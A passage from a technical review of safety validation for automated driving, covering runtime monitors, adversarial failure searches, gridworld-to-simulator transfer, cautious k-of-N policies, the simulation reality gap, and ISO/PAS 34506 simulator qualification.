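Much of the improvement comes from driving more slowly, but the monitored car was also faster than cars with other uncertainty estimates at the same collision frequency. It still crashed in some runs. Its fallback was limited because no policy could go below 20 m/s, and its conformal method guarantees only a long-run average. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy that received the error bound as an input and had to learn its own response. At the highest speed limit, it lasted only 20.1 seconds. Like the agent that Grabowsky and colleagues gave information about missing cars, it did not learn to use the information to drive more cautiously, whereas a fixed switching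 rule did make the car more cautious.

A monitor must also warn early enough for the fallback to work, which is hard. The most accurate predictor that Mao and colleagues tested for the racing car in 2025 classified 18% of unsafe outcomes as safe when it looked 60 frames ahead, and 36% at 180 frames. A monitor can also fail in the same conditions as the perception it checks. The share of unsafe images that one of their networks classified as safe rose from 0.4% to 53% when the images differed strongly from the training data. Adapting the network to each new image reduced this to 7%.

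Even a good monitor only reduces the failure rate. If it catches 82% of failures in time and the fallback manoeuvre succeeds 90% of the time, together they prevent 74% of failures, and about a quarter still occur.

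## Do findings in a gridworld carry over to driving?

Researchers often try a new method in a gridworld before they try it in a driving simulator. An algorithm that searches for failures runs only in a simulator, so its results only need to carry over from the gridworld to the simulator. Results for a driving policy also need to carry over from the simulator to the road.

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. An algorithm meant to solve a simulator may restart it from any state or run a thousand copies at once, but an agent that has to learn in the real world can do neither. A search for failures may therefore use shortcuts that a car learning on the road could not.

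### Reusing old failure searches

A search for failures usually starts from scratch after every software update. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested whether an adversary can reuse what it learned from earlier versions. Their adversary learns a value $Q(s, x)$, the total reward it can expect if it applies disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and chooses the best disturbances afterwards. For a new version of the system, it combines the values from $k$ earlier searches with values that it learns from scratch:

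$$Q(s, x) = w_0(s)\,Q_0(s, x) + w_1(s)\,Q_1(s, x) + \dots + w_k(s)\,Q_k(s, x).$$

The values $Q_1$ to $Q_k$ come from the earlier searches, and $Q_0$ is new. A small neural network sets the attention weights $w_i(s)$, which add up to one, separately for each state. Suppose an update removes a car's blind spot on the left but not the one on the right. The network can put nearly all the weight on the old values when the pedestrian is on the right and rely on the new ones when the pedestrian is on the left.

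This works less well if the systems fail in different ways, so Corso and Kochenderfer added a second version that transforms both the state that enters each old network and the values that come out. For example, if a new gridworld is the mirror image of an old one, the old solution is correct only once its positions and moves are mirrored too. They compared both versions with a search from scratch and with fine-tuning, which retrains only the last layer of the most recent network.

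The gridworld has two agents. One is the system under test, which heads for cells with a reward. It moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to a random cell within reach. The adversary controls the other agent, which can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is. A failure occurs when both agents are in the same cell. In the driving simulator, a car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model meets a crossing pedestrian, whose acceleration the adversary controls. The car has a blind spot in a fixed direction.

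The gridworld and driving experiments each have two sets of tasks. In the first set, the system improves from one task to the next. The researchers saved ten versions of the gridworld agent during its training and made ten versions of the car, shrinking its blind spot from 30 to 6 degrees. In the second set, the systems are about equally good but behave differently. The gridworld agents have different layouts to cross, and the nine cars have blind spots of different widths and directions. The researchers picked these nine from 30 because an attack that works on one tends to fail on another.

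| | Gridworld | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Initial performance | Better with old solutions, but least so for different layouts | Better with old solutions |
| Final performance with weighted solutions | Better than from scratch | Better than from scratch |
| Final performance with fine-tuning | Worse than from scratch | Worse for differing blind spots, but not for the shrinking one |
| Training steps, improving system | Up to 50% fewer on some tasks | Over 90% fewer on some tasks |
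| Training steps, differing systems | More than from scratch without transformations, up to 50% fewer with them | On many tasks, fewer with transformations than without |

Most of the trends were the same in the gridworld and in driving. The head start shrank as the system improved, and it tended to grow with the number of old solutions when the systems differed. But the sizes of the effects differed. From the gridworld results alone, a tester would have expected to save at most half the training steps and would have given up on fine-tuning.

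Performance here means the adversary's reward, which is a poor measure of how many kinds of failure the adversary finds. After an update, a tester most wants to know about new faults, but reusing old solutions may steer the search towards old faults. Corso and Kochenderfer left it to later work to study which failures each method finds.

### A slip and a blind spot

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state how a benchmark corresponds to the underlying mathematical problem. The advice is meant for reinforcement learning in general, but it is useful here. In POMDP terms, the gridworld's uncertainty is in the transition probabilities $T$, because the agent sometimes slips. The car moves exactly as commanded, but its observations are faulty.

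The gridworld draws a new slip at every step, so a long series of slips is unlikely, whereas a blind spot persists. At a distance of 20 metres, a 30-degree blind spot is 10.7 metres wide, and a pedestrian at the simulator's top speed of 3 m/s would need 3.6 seconds to cross it in front of a stationary car. A 6-degree blind spot at the same distance is 2.1 metres wide and would take 0.7 seconds to cross.

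This may explain part of the difference in training steps. The narrow blind spot lies in the middle of the wide one, so a pedestrian who stayed near the middle is also hidden from the improved car, and the old attack still works. A gridworld agent that has trained for longer can behave differently anywhere on the grid. Its slips also make the same attack succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the adversary needs more runs to identify good attacks. The study can't separate these explanations because the two worlds differ in too many ways. Testing a gridworld agent with a blind spot would help separate them and would require very few resources.

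### An obstacle in an unfamiliar place

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a gridworld to study a driving policy instead of a search. A car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. It can travel three cells per step but sees only two cells ahead. It earns one point for each cell it moves forward. It loses two points for each ditch cell it crosses, and points equal to twice its current speed for driving over an obstacle.

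During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the test, they also appear on the road. The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward from the training data, using different random starting weights and a different data order for each. The training data included no feedback about collisions on the road, so the networks' predictions for them could differ. Some predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in the ditch.

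The $k$-of-$N$ rule makes the policy account for this disagreement. In each of 100 rounds, it draws $N = 20$ of the networks, scores the current policy under each, and adjusts the policy to do better under the $k$ networks where it scored lowest. Setting $k = 1$ optimizes for nearly the worst case, and $k = 20$ optimizes for the average.

Suppose the car is moving at three cells per step towards an obstacle, and two of the 20 networks treat a collision on the road like one in the ditch. Considering only this step, driving on is worth $3 - 6 = -3$ points under those two networks and 3 points under the other 18. Changing lanes loses one cell of progress, so it is worth 2 points under all 20. Driving on averages 2.4 points over all 20 networks, which is better than changing lanes. But its average over the $k$ worst networks is $3 - 12/k$, which is below 2 whenever $k$ is less than 12, so a policy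 with $k = 10$ changes lanes.

The results are consistent with this. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, while policies that relied on the average or on a single network almost always drove at full speed. The comparison is qualitative because the researchers deliberately defined no reward for the unfamiliar road.

The rule depends on having enough pessimistic networks. If 10% of the networks predict that a collision on the road is bad, a draw of 20 contains none of them 12% of the time. If only 1% do, this happens 82% of the time, so even the strictest rule will usually not make the car slow down. In a related test, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then showed them pictures of clothing and gave the policy a "help" action. With $k = 1$, the policy chose this action for 89% of the pictures when each picture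 had its own policy, but for only 29% when one policy had to cover them all. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering $k$ did not make the policy more cautious.

The method also has limits, which its developers acknowledge. It keeps a table of all states, calculates the exact value of the policy in every round, and assumes that the transition probabilities are known. They call this last assumption strong and say that most practical uses would have to relax it. In their opening example, a car encounters snow for the first time, and the road looks different and the tyres grip less. The method could respond to the new appearance, but it would have to know in advance how the car moves on snow.

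Another difference between this gridworld and a road is that the networks receive the obstacles as a separate layer of the image. The car always detects an obstacle ahead but has no information that hitting it is bad. Developers of real cars usually have the opposite problem. They can easily penalise collisions in the software, but the software may not recognise what is in front of the car, as happened in Tempe. The gridworld is a better match for cases where the object is visible but the harm is unclear, such as a plastic bag or a flooded stretch of road.

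The experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues in the CARLA simulator doesn't show that the gridworld method would work in a driving simulator. Their agents also drove more defensively when perception was unreliable, but they had trained with invisible cars and could learn from the collisions. The gridworld car slowed down for a danger it had never experienced.

### From two vehicles to five

A third study carried over the calculation of the failure probability $V(s)$ itself. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) divides the scene into pairs of vehicles to keep the number of states manageable. In its largest test, a car is about to turn left at a T-junction onto a road with four other vehicles. It describes each vehicle by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, which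 makes 900 states. The five vehicles together have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ states, but the four pairs that include the car under test have only 3.2 million in total.

Once $V$ is known, it tells the adversary how to sample failures. If disturbance $x$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the adversary should choose it with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

A disturbance is therefore chosen more often if it is common in ordinary traffic or if a failure is likely afterwards. Multiplying these probabilities over a run cancels every $V$ except the first and the last. A run that fails has $V = 1$ at the end, so it is sampled with its natural probability divided by the failure probability at the start. This is the ideal distribution $q^*$ for importance sampling. In the three-cell world, the detector would miss in 69% of steps, the brakes would fail in the other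 31%, and every run would end in a crash.

For five vehicles, a neural network estimates $V$ as a weighted sum of the four pair values and a value learned from runs with all the vehicles, just as the transfer study combined old solutions. The researchers compared this sampler with three others:

| Sampler | Runs that fail, two vehicles | Runs that fail, five vehicles | Log-likelihood of disturbances, five vehicles |
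|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.8% | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% | −0.95 |

With five vehicles, dynamic programming found about 200 times as many failures as simulating ordinary traffic and 80 times as many as the cross-entropy method. Corso and colleagues report a gain of one to two orders of magnitude over importance sampling, but the gain was only sevenfold over the sampler with equally likely disturbances, whose failures were much less plausible. However many failures each method finds, the car's own failure probability under the traffic model is still about 0.11%.

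The two-vehicle result also gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using the grid. With an exact $V$, every run that started where a collision is possible would fail, but only 16.7% of runs failed. Some starting positions may not allow a collision. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the coarse grid, since real positions and speeds fall between its 15 values.

### What the pairs leave out

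Seven possible disturbances for each of four vehicles give $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations per step. To keep the problem manageable, Corso and colleagues let only one vehicle deviate from normal driving at each step, which leaves 28. They acknowledge that this simplifies the possible failures.

In the traffic model, each vehicle deviates in 2.4% of steps. If the vehicles did so independently, two or more would deviate in the same step 0.33% of the time, or in about one in eight seven-second runs of 39 steps. Many of the failures caused by simultaneous deviations could probably still occur if the deviations were one step apart, because a step lasts only 0.18 seconds. But real drivers often react to the same event. Several may brake at once when an ambulance approaches, and a model that treats vehicles as independent makes this far too rare.

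The weighted sum also can't exceed the largest pair value, because its weights add up to one. If each of four vehicles has an independent 1% chance of hitting the car, the chance that at least one does is about 3.9%, but the weighted average is 1%. The value learned from full runs has to supply the difference. This matters little for sampling, where an error that affects all next states equally cancels out, but it would matter to anyone who read the estimate as a failure probability. The learned value also has to account for collisions that require three vehicles, which can be learned only from runs in which they occur.

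### Simple and detailed simulators compared

Researchers fairly often test one method in both gridworlds and driving simulations. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), uses two gridworlds and two driving scenarios. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) tests a method for safe learning in a gridworld and in CarGoal, where a simulated car has to reach a goal. The learned policy never entered an unsafe state in the gridworld, and this result carried over to CarGoal. But the paper's theory assumes that an agent can get from any safe state to any other, which is true only in the gridworld, so the mathematical support for the result does not extend to CarGoal.

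A stronger test would rank the same methods in a gridworld and in a driving simulator, then measure how well the two rankings agree. A non-exhaustive search for such studies from 2025 and 2026 found none. The closest evidence compares simple driving simulators with detailed ones. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. Their simple simulators give the driving software the true positions of other road users and use simplified vehicle physics. A gridworld makes similar simplifications and also divides space into discrete cells.

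The simple and detailed simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Almost all of these matching results were safe runs, and only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten in all, ended in failure in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in the simple simulator, 6.5% for one system and 9.3% for the other also failed in the detailed one. Of the failures in the detailed simulator, the simple one revealed 11% for one system and 25% for the other.

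The published percentages imply that about 9% of all scenarios for the first system and 12% for the second failed in the detailed simulator, so for both systems, a scenario that failed in the simple simulator was less likely than average to fail in the detailed one. Ten shared failures are too few for precise figures, and the paper is inconsistent about which simulator had more failures. Even so, its results give no reason to trust a failure that has occurred only in the simple simulator.

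The mismatch can also ruin a search. In a scenario where another vehicle cuts in, six searches in the simple simulator, with about 600 runs each, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about half as many runs.

Sorokin and colleagues still found a use for the simple simulator. They trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and ran a scenario in the detailed one only when the classifier predicted that they might disagree. This found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same amount of time. Choosing a simulator at random found only about a sixth fewer failures than using the classifier, so most of the gain came from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier.

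Some testers count a failure as genuine only if it occurs in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies this rule to three simulators with equivalent capabilities. A gridworld can't be one of them because it can't run the driving software. Comparing simulators also won't reveal a flaw they all share, such as pedestrians who always walk at a constant speed.

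### Does failing in a gridworld rule a method out?

A gridworld can disprove a general claim about an algorithm, because a general claim has to hold in small worlds as well as large ones. If an algorithm is supposed to find the most likely failure of any system, and it returns a brake failure in a three-cell world where another failure is more likely, the claim is false.

In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) give an example from general reinforcement learning. In one of their toy worlds, the Rainbow algorithm did poorly at a task that a simpler algorithm handled well. They traced the problem to a faulty component in a widely used software library, then found the same problem in more complex environments. A training run in the toy world took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time for one on an Atari game.

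On the other hand, a method may fail in a gridworld because the gridworld lacks something the method needs. A search guided by the distance between a car and a pedestrian gets little guidance if that distance is always one, two or three cells. The gridworld may also be badly designed or contain errors. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns researchers not to assume that a published environment is correct or sensible. Fine-tuning did worse than a search from scratch in both sets of gridworld tasks, but not in the driving tests of the car with the shrinking blind spot.

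If a method gives a wrong answer to a problem it should provably solve, that is a good reason to reject the method, or at least to look for a bug. Slow learning or a low score is a much weaker reason, because the method may suit a different kind of problem.

### What does passing predict?

Passing a gridworld test is usually less informative than failing one, because many methods that are useless for driving can solve a small grid. Suppose 20% of new methods work in a driving simulator, and 95% of those pass a gridworld test, compared with 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a method works in the simulator from 20% to 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

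These numbers are invented, but they show how to make a pass in the gridworld stronger evidence. If the gridworld includes whatever makes methods fail in the driving simulator, such as a persistent blind spot, fewer bad methods will pass. If only 20% of them do, a pass raises the chance that a method is good to 54%. Adding such a feature may therefore be more useful than adding more cells.

Among gridworld findings, evidence that an algorithm is correct carries over best. An estimator that gives the right failure probability in many small worlds probably has no basic error in its formula or code. It can still fail in a simulator because of problems that don't arise in small worlds, such as hundreds of disturbances per run or a sampler that never reaches some of the failures.

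Trends carry over less reliably. Rajan and colleagues found that a simulated robot in a toy world learned best when each action lasted for a particular length of time. When they adjusted the same setting in more complex simulated robots, performance doubled in some cases. But they caution that toy worlds give only high-level insights, distinguish poorly between similar algorithms and can't determine the settings for complex environments. Those settings can matter a great deal. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, the learning rate alone determined whether a search found collisions nearly always or only rarely.

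Rankings of algorithms are even less stable, and can change with the choice of tasks alone. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) drew thousands of random subsets from a large collection of reinforcement learning tasks. On some subsets of only 10 or 12 tasks, a different algorithm ranked first than on the full collection. Rankings were more stable on larger subsets. AI Safety Gridworlds has nine environments, so it would be a small benchmark by this standard.

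The transfer study compared four methods in two worlds, and their rankings were similar but not identical. Even identical rankings would have been weak evidence, since two random rankings of four methods match one time in 24, compared with one time in 720 for six methods. A convincing study would need at least six methods, several gridworlds and several driving scenarios.

Failure rates in a gridworld do not carry over to driving. The gridworld agent slips 30% of the time because its designers chose that number, and a different choice would give a different collision rate. A relation between rates can carry over, however. In the three-cell world, glare that blinded the camera for the whole approach in 1% of runs kept the failure probability above 1%, however good the detector was otherwise. The same relation holds for a real car that relies on one camera and cannot stop without detecting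 the pedestrian, but only measurements on real roads can show how often glare lasts that long.

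## When does a simulated result count as evidence about real roads?

The designers of a driving simulator choose its weather, traffic and sensor data. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap. According to the review, the evidence needed depends on whether the goal is to find failures, compare two versions of the software, decide whether a system passes, or estimate its risk on the road. For example, a simulator that gets the crash rate wrong can still expose a bug, which engineers can then confirm on a track.

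### Five kinds of simulation

| Kind | What the driving software receives | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Sensor data from a recorded drive | Perception and single decisions | Nothing reacts to the car |
| Reactive traffic | Positions of simulated road users | Planning and interaction | No real perception |
| Rendered sensors | Images and lidar points from a hand-built 3D world | Perception and policy together | The images look artificial |
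| Reconstructed scene | Images from a 3D model of a recorded street | Perception and policy together | Images get worse away from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | Images predicted by a neural network | Perception and policy together | The network can add or lose objects |

Many reconstructed scenes use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a large number of small, partly transparent blobs of colour. A computer adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from positions where the camera never was.

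A generative world model predicts the next camera images from the earlier ones and the car's planned motion. The driving policy then makes a new plan from those images, and the cycle repeats. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports that its model generates four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. At 15 m/s, a car travels 3.75 metres between frames, so a test at this rate can't show the effect of detecting a pedestrian a tenth of a second late.

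World models learn mostly from recorded driving, which contains very few crashes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds simulated crashes from CARLA and other graphics engines, and dangerous scenes that a video generator produced from 10,000 ordinary driving clips. The model therefore learns about crashes partly from other simulators, including any errors they contain.

Tests also differ in how much of the vehicle is real. In software-in-the-loop testing, only the driving software is real. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts such as the car's control computer. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car responds to virtual surroundings, as in the track tests by Feng and colleagues. Mixed reality inserts virtual objects into a real car's sensor data.

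### A good score on recorded drives

Replaying logs is usually an open-loop test, in which the policy's actions don't affect what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such a test takes few resources and is repeatable, but cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover from a mistake.

Suppose a policy plans one second ahead, and each plan ends 20 centimetres to the left of where the human driver ended up. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error stays at 20 centimetres. In closed-loop simulation, each plan starts where the last one ended. If the policy never corrects the drift, the car is two metres too far left after ten seconds and may be in the next lane.

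Published scores show that open-loop error can be misleading. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares open-loop error with closed-loop driving score for seven driving systems. UniAD stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-lowest driving score, 38 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, and the highest driving score, 66. Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between error and driving score is only −0.14, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving.

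The open-loop benchmark NAVSIM uses a better score, which checks the planned path for safety and progress instead of comparing it with the human one:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply everything else, so a plan that ends in an at-fault collision can lose its whole score. For eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA.

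However, the driving score is a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route scores 50, more than the 40 given to a car that stops safely after 40% of the route. The collision term $NC$ alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive had the best collision term of the eight but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame this on penalties for slow driving, although they say the scoring rules they used for this comparison report speed separately.

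Artificial images could also worsen closed-loop results, so researchers have to separate their effect from the loop's. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this with scenes reconstructed from nuScenes. In the open loop, three driving policies performed almost as well on the reconstructed images as on the originals. When UniAD drove in the closed loop, its error grew considerably as it predicted further ahead. The images were nearly the same, so the growth came mainly from the car's own earlier actions.

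Open-loop tests can still identify a poor policy. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds real traffic scenes in a simulator and compares five systems. The same system came last in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, although a different system came first in each.

### Sensors and road users

First, the simulated sensor data can be unrealistic. An image can look convincing to a person and still change what a neural network detects, so a useful test compares the resulting driving plans. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for world models, does this by measuring the distance between the paths a planner chooses from generated and real video.

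*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares a planner's output on real frames before and after they pass through its simulator's image processing. The processing moved the planned position four seconds ahead by a median of 0.15 metres and left the decision to go or stop unchanged in 99.0% of frames. This is close agreement, but the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 56 times in half a minute. If the disagreements were independent, 43% of half-minute runs would contain at least one go-or-stop disagreement. Many would be harmless because the next plan would correct them. Because the comparison uses real frames, it doesn't show how good the simulator's images are once the simulated car has left the recorded path.

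Simulated road users can be unrealistic by yielding too little or too much. Suppose a car replayed from a recording follows 20 metres behind the test car, both at 15 m/s. The new policy brakes at 3 m/s² at a point where the original driver didn't. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the test car after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. Simulated drivers that react to the test car avoid this false collision, but if they always give way, they can hide a collision that would happen on a real road.

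Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers and usually control every vehicle in the scene. In a safety test, the driving system being evaluated controls one of the vehicles and may drive in ways that are rare in the model's training data. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) adds two metrics to an established realism score to measure how well such models work as closed-loop training environments. It also proposes extra training for scenes where the model controls only some of the vehicles.

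### How often is there fog?

Even with perfect sensors and road users, the failure probability depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a thousand in fog and on one in a million otherwise. If 1% of trips are in fog, the total is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1.1}{100{,}000}.$$

If fog is really present on 3% of trips, the total failure rate is 3.1 in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulates 100 million trips with 1% fog will see about 1,100 failures and calculate a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.16 in 100,000. More runs make the interval narrower, but it stays around the wrong value. Importance sampling doesn't help, because its weights adjust the result to match the same assumed 1% fog rate.

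The tester therefore has to estimate how common fog is from a source other than the simulator, such as weather records. If 10 out of 1,000 recorded days were foggy, the true share could be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If trips are spread evenly over the days, the failure probability is then between 0.6 and 1.9 in 100,000. This calculation requires no new simulations if the tester has reported the two failure rates separately.

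Excluding fog from the operational design domain reduces risk only to the extent that the car can recognise fog. If it mistakes one foggy trip in ten for a clear one and drives, it fails on about two trips in a million when fog is present 1% of the time, and on about four in a million when it is present 3% of the time.

How often fog occurs is easy to estimate because weather stations measure it. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, so a developer has to estimate that from road recordings. If the recordings never show such a cyclist, the simulator may leave the event out.

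### Running the same test twice

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. They recommend reporting both. An overall agreement rate can hide the difference. If only 1% of scenarios end in failure on the road, a simulator that never shows a failure would still match the real outcome in 99% of them.

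Such checks are rare. Of the 235 studies in their review, 107 compared sensor data or perception results and 96 compared behaviour or paths, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only eight reported how often the system passed or how often a person had to take over.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system was an end-to-end neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it. The cars had to stay in the lane and avoid obstacles on an easy course, on a hard course, and in a new room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane:

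| System and course | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | (not run) | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
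| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | (not run) | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car failed 5 of 29, but the simulation reproduced none of the real failures. All the simulated failures occurred on a course that the real car completed every time with the same system. A tester who saw only the totals might wrongly think the simulator was fairly accurate.

The experiment also shows where the differences came from. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car's travel distance was off by 30% and its left-turn radius by 45%. Using the real car with simulated sensors almost eliminated both errors, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the hard course, so the simulated images were the more likely cause. For the modular system, the researchers replaced the detected obstacle positions with the true ones. The real car then completed all eight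 runs, which shows that its four earlier failures came from faulty detection, a problem that the simulator's ideal lidar data had hidden.

Mixed-reality tests produced as many failures as real tests on every course, but some of this agreement could be luck. With four failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could be from 16% to 84%. The tests were also indoors, at walking pace or slower, with stationary obstacles and no traffic, so they don't show how well a simulator reproduces other drivers.

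In an earlier study with a full-size car, *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to overtake in scenes built from recorded images and then tested it on a real road. In simulation, 13% of overtaking runs in a garage and 17% on rural roads required an intervention. On the real road, the safety driver intervened in 3 of 63 trials, or 5%. The lower rate on the road doesn't show that the simulator was too pessimistic, because the conditions differed. In simulation, any contact between the cars counted as an intervention, whereas on the road the safety driver decided when to take over. The real car also drove at about half the speed used to record the images and started from more difficult positions.

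All three real interventions came in the 31 trials in which the car overtook on the right, rather than the 32 in which it overtook on the left. The researchers suspect that the camera had shifted slightly since it was calibrated for the simulator. A one-degree shift makes an object five metres ahead appear about 9 centimetres from its true position. A simulator with a perfectly aligned camera would not reveal this problem, however realistic its images were.

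### Can a world model rank two versions?

Developers often need to know only whether a new version is better than the old one. For this, the simulator has to rank the versions correctly, even if its failure rates are wrong.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes its world model as a simulator that can be used for both training and evaluating a policy. The developers trained a policy in the model, then scored that policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes. A good score would show that the model is useful for training, but not that policies rank the same in the model as they do on real roads.

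To check whether versions of a driving policy rank in the same order in simulation as on real roads, a developer has to test several of them in both. Six would be too few, because even if the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

Even a perfect correlation between simulator and road results would not establish the probability of failure on the road. If every version failed ten times as often on the road as in the simulator, the simulator would still rank the versions correctly and the correlation would be the same. The result also may not extend to a version with a very different design, because its perception might react differently to generated images.

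*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tested how simulated images affect driving by changing only the sensor simulator. It ran the same policy with a generative world model and with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, using the same traffic, vehicle physics and starting situation. Any difference in driving must therefore come from the sensor simulator. But the test compares two NVIDIA simulators only with each other, so real drives are still needed to find out which one matches real driving more closely.

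### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, provided that the tester measures its errors. The Safe Autonomy Research Group's *Test Environment*, from the University of Warwick, lists combining evidence from different test environments among the group's research questions. One method, which Lambertenghi and colleagues mention in their review, uses control variates. The tester runs some scenarios both on a track and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation alone. The estimate of the real failure rate is

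$$\hat{P} = \bar{r} + \beta\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{paired}}),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the share of track runs that failed, $\bar{s}_{\text{paired}}$ the share of failures when the simulator ran the same scenarios, and $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ the share in the large simulated set. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the simulated results affect the estimate.

Suppose a car fails in 8 of 100 scenarios on the track, in 5 of the same 100 in simulation, and in 7% of 10,000 further simulated scenarios. The paired scenarios were evidently a little easier than average, so with $\beta = 1$ the estimated track failure rate rises by the 2-point difference between the simulated rates, from 8% to 10%. If the tester drew all the scenarios at random from the same distribution and fixed $\beta$ in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is inaccurate.

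The benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same scenario. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a very large simulated set, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times that of the track runs alone. A tester who would need 100 track runs without the simulator then needs 36 if the correlation is 0.8, but 91 if it is 0.3. In the comparison by Sorokin and colleagues, a failure in the simple simulator hardly helped to predict a failure in the detailed one, so a pair like that would save almost no runs. The method also can't correct the share of fog, because the tester chooses the scenarios for both the track and the simulator.

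### Three levels of qualification

Until recently, no international method existed for judging whether a simulator is good enough to provide safety evidence. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), from WMG at the University of Warwick, recommended creating a qualification process for virtual test environments. The following year, UN working documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) included draft provisions on the credibility of virtual testing.

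The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification for qualifying these simulation environments. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* announced it in November 2026. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, and Transport Canada funded the underlying research. Manufacturers can use the specification to support the evidence they submit under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

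It provides for qualification at three levels, which a simulated braking test can illustrate:

- **Performance of the simulation environment.** Does the simulated car stop in the same distance as the real one, and does the simulated lidar detect a pedestrian at the same range?
- **Process of developing the environment.** Did the developers document their assumptions about tyres and brakes, and did they repeat their checks after changing the software?
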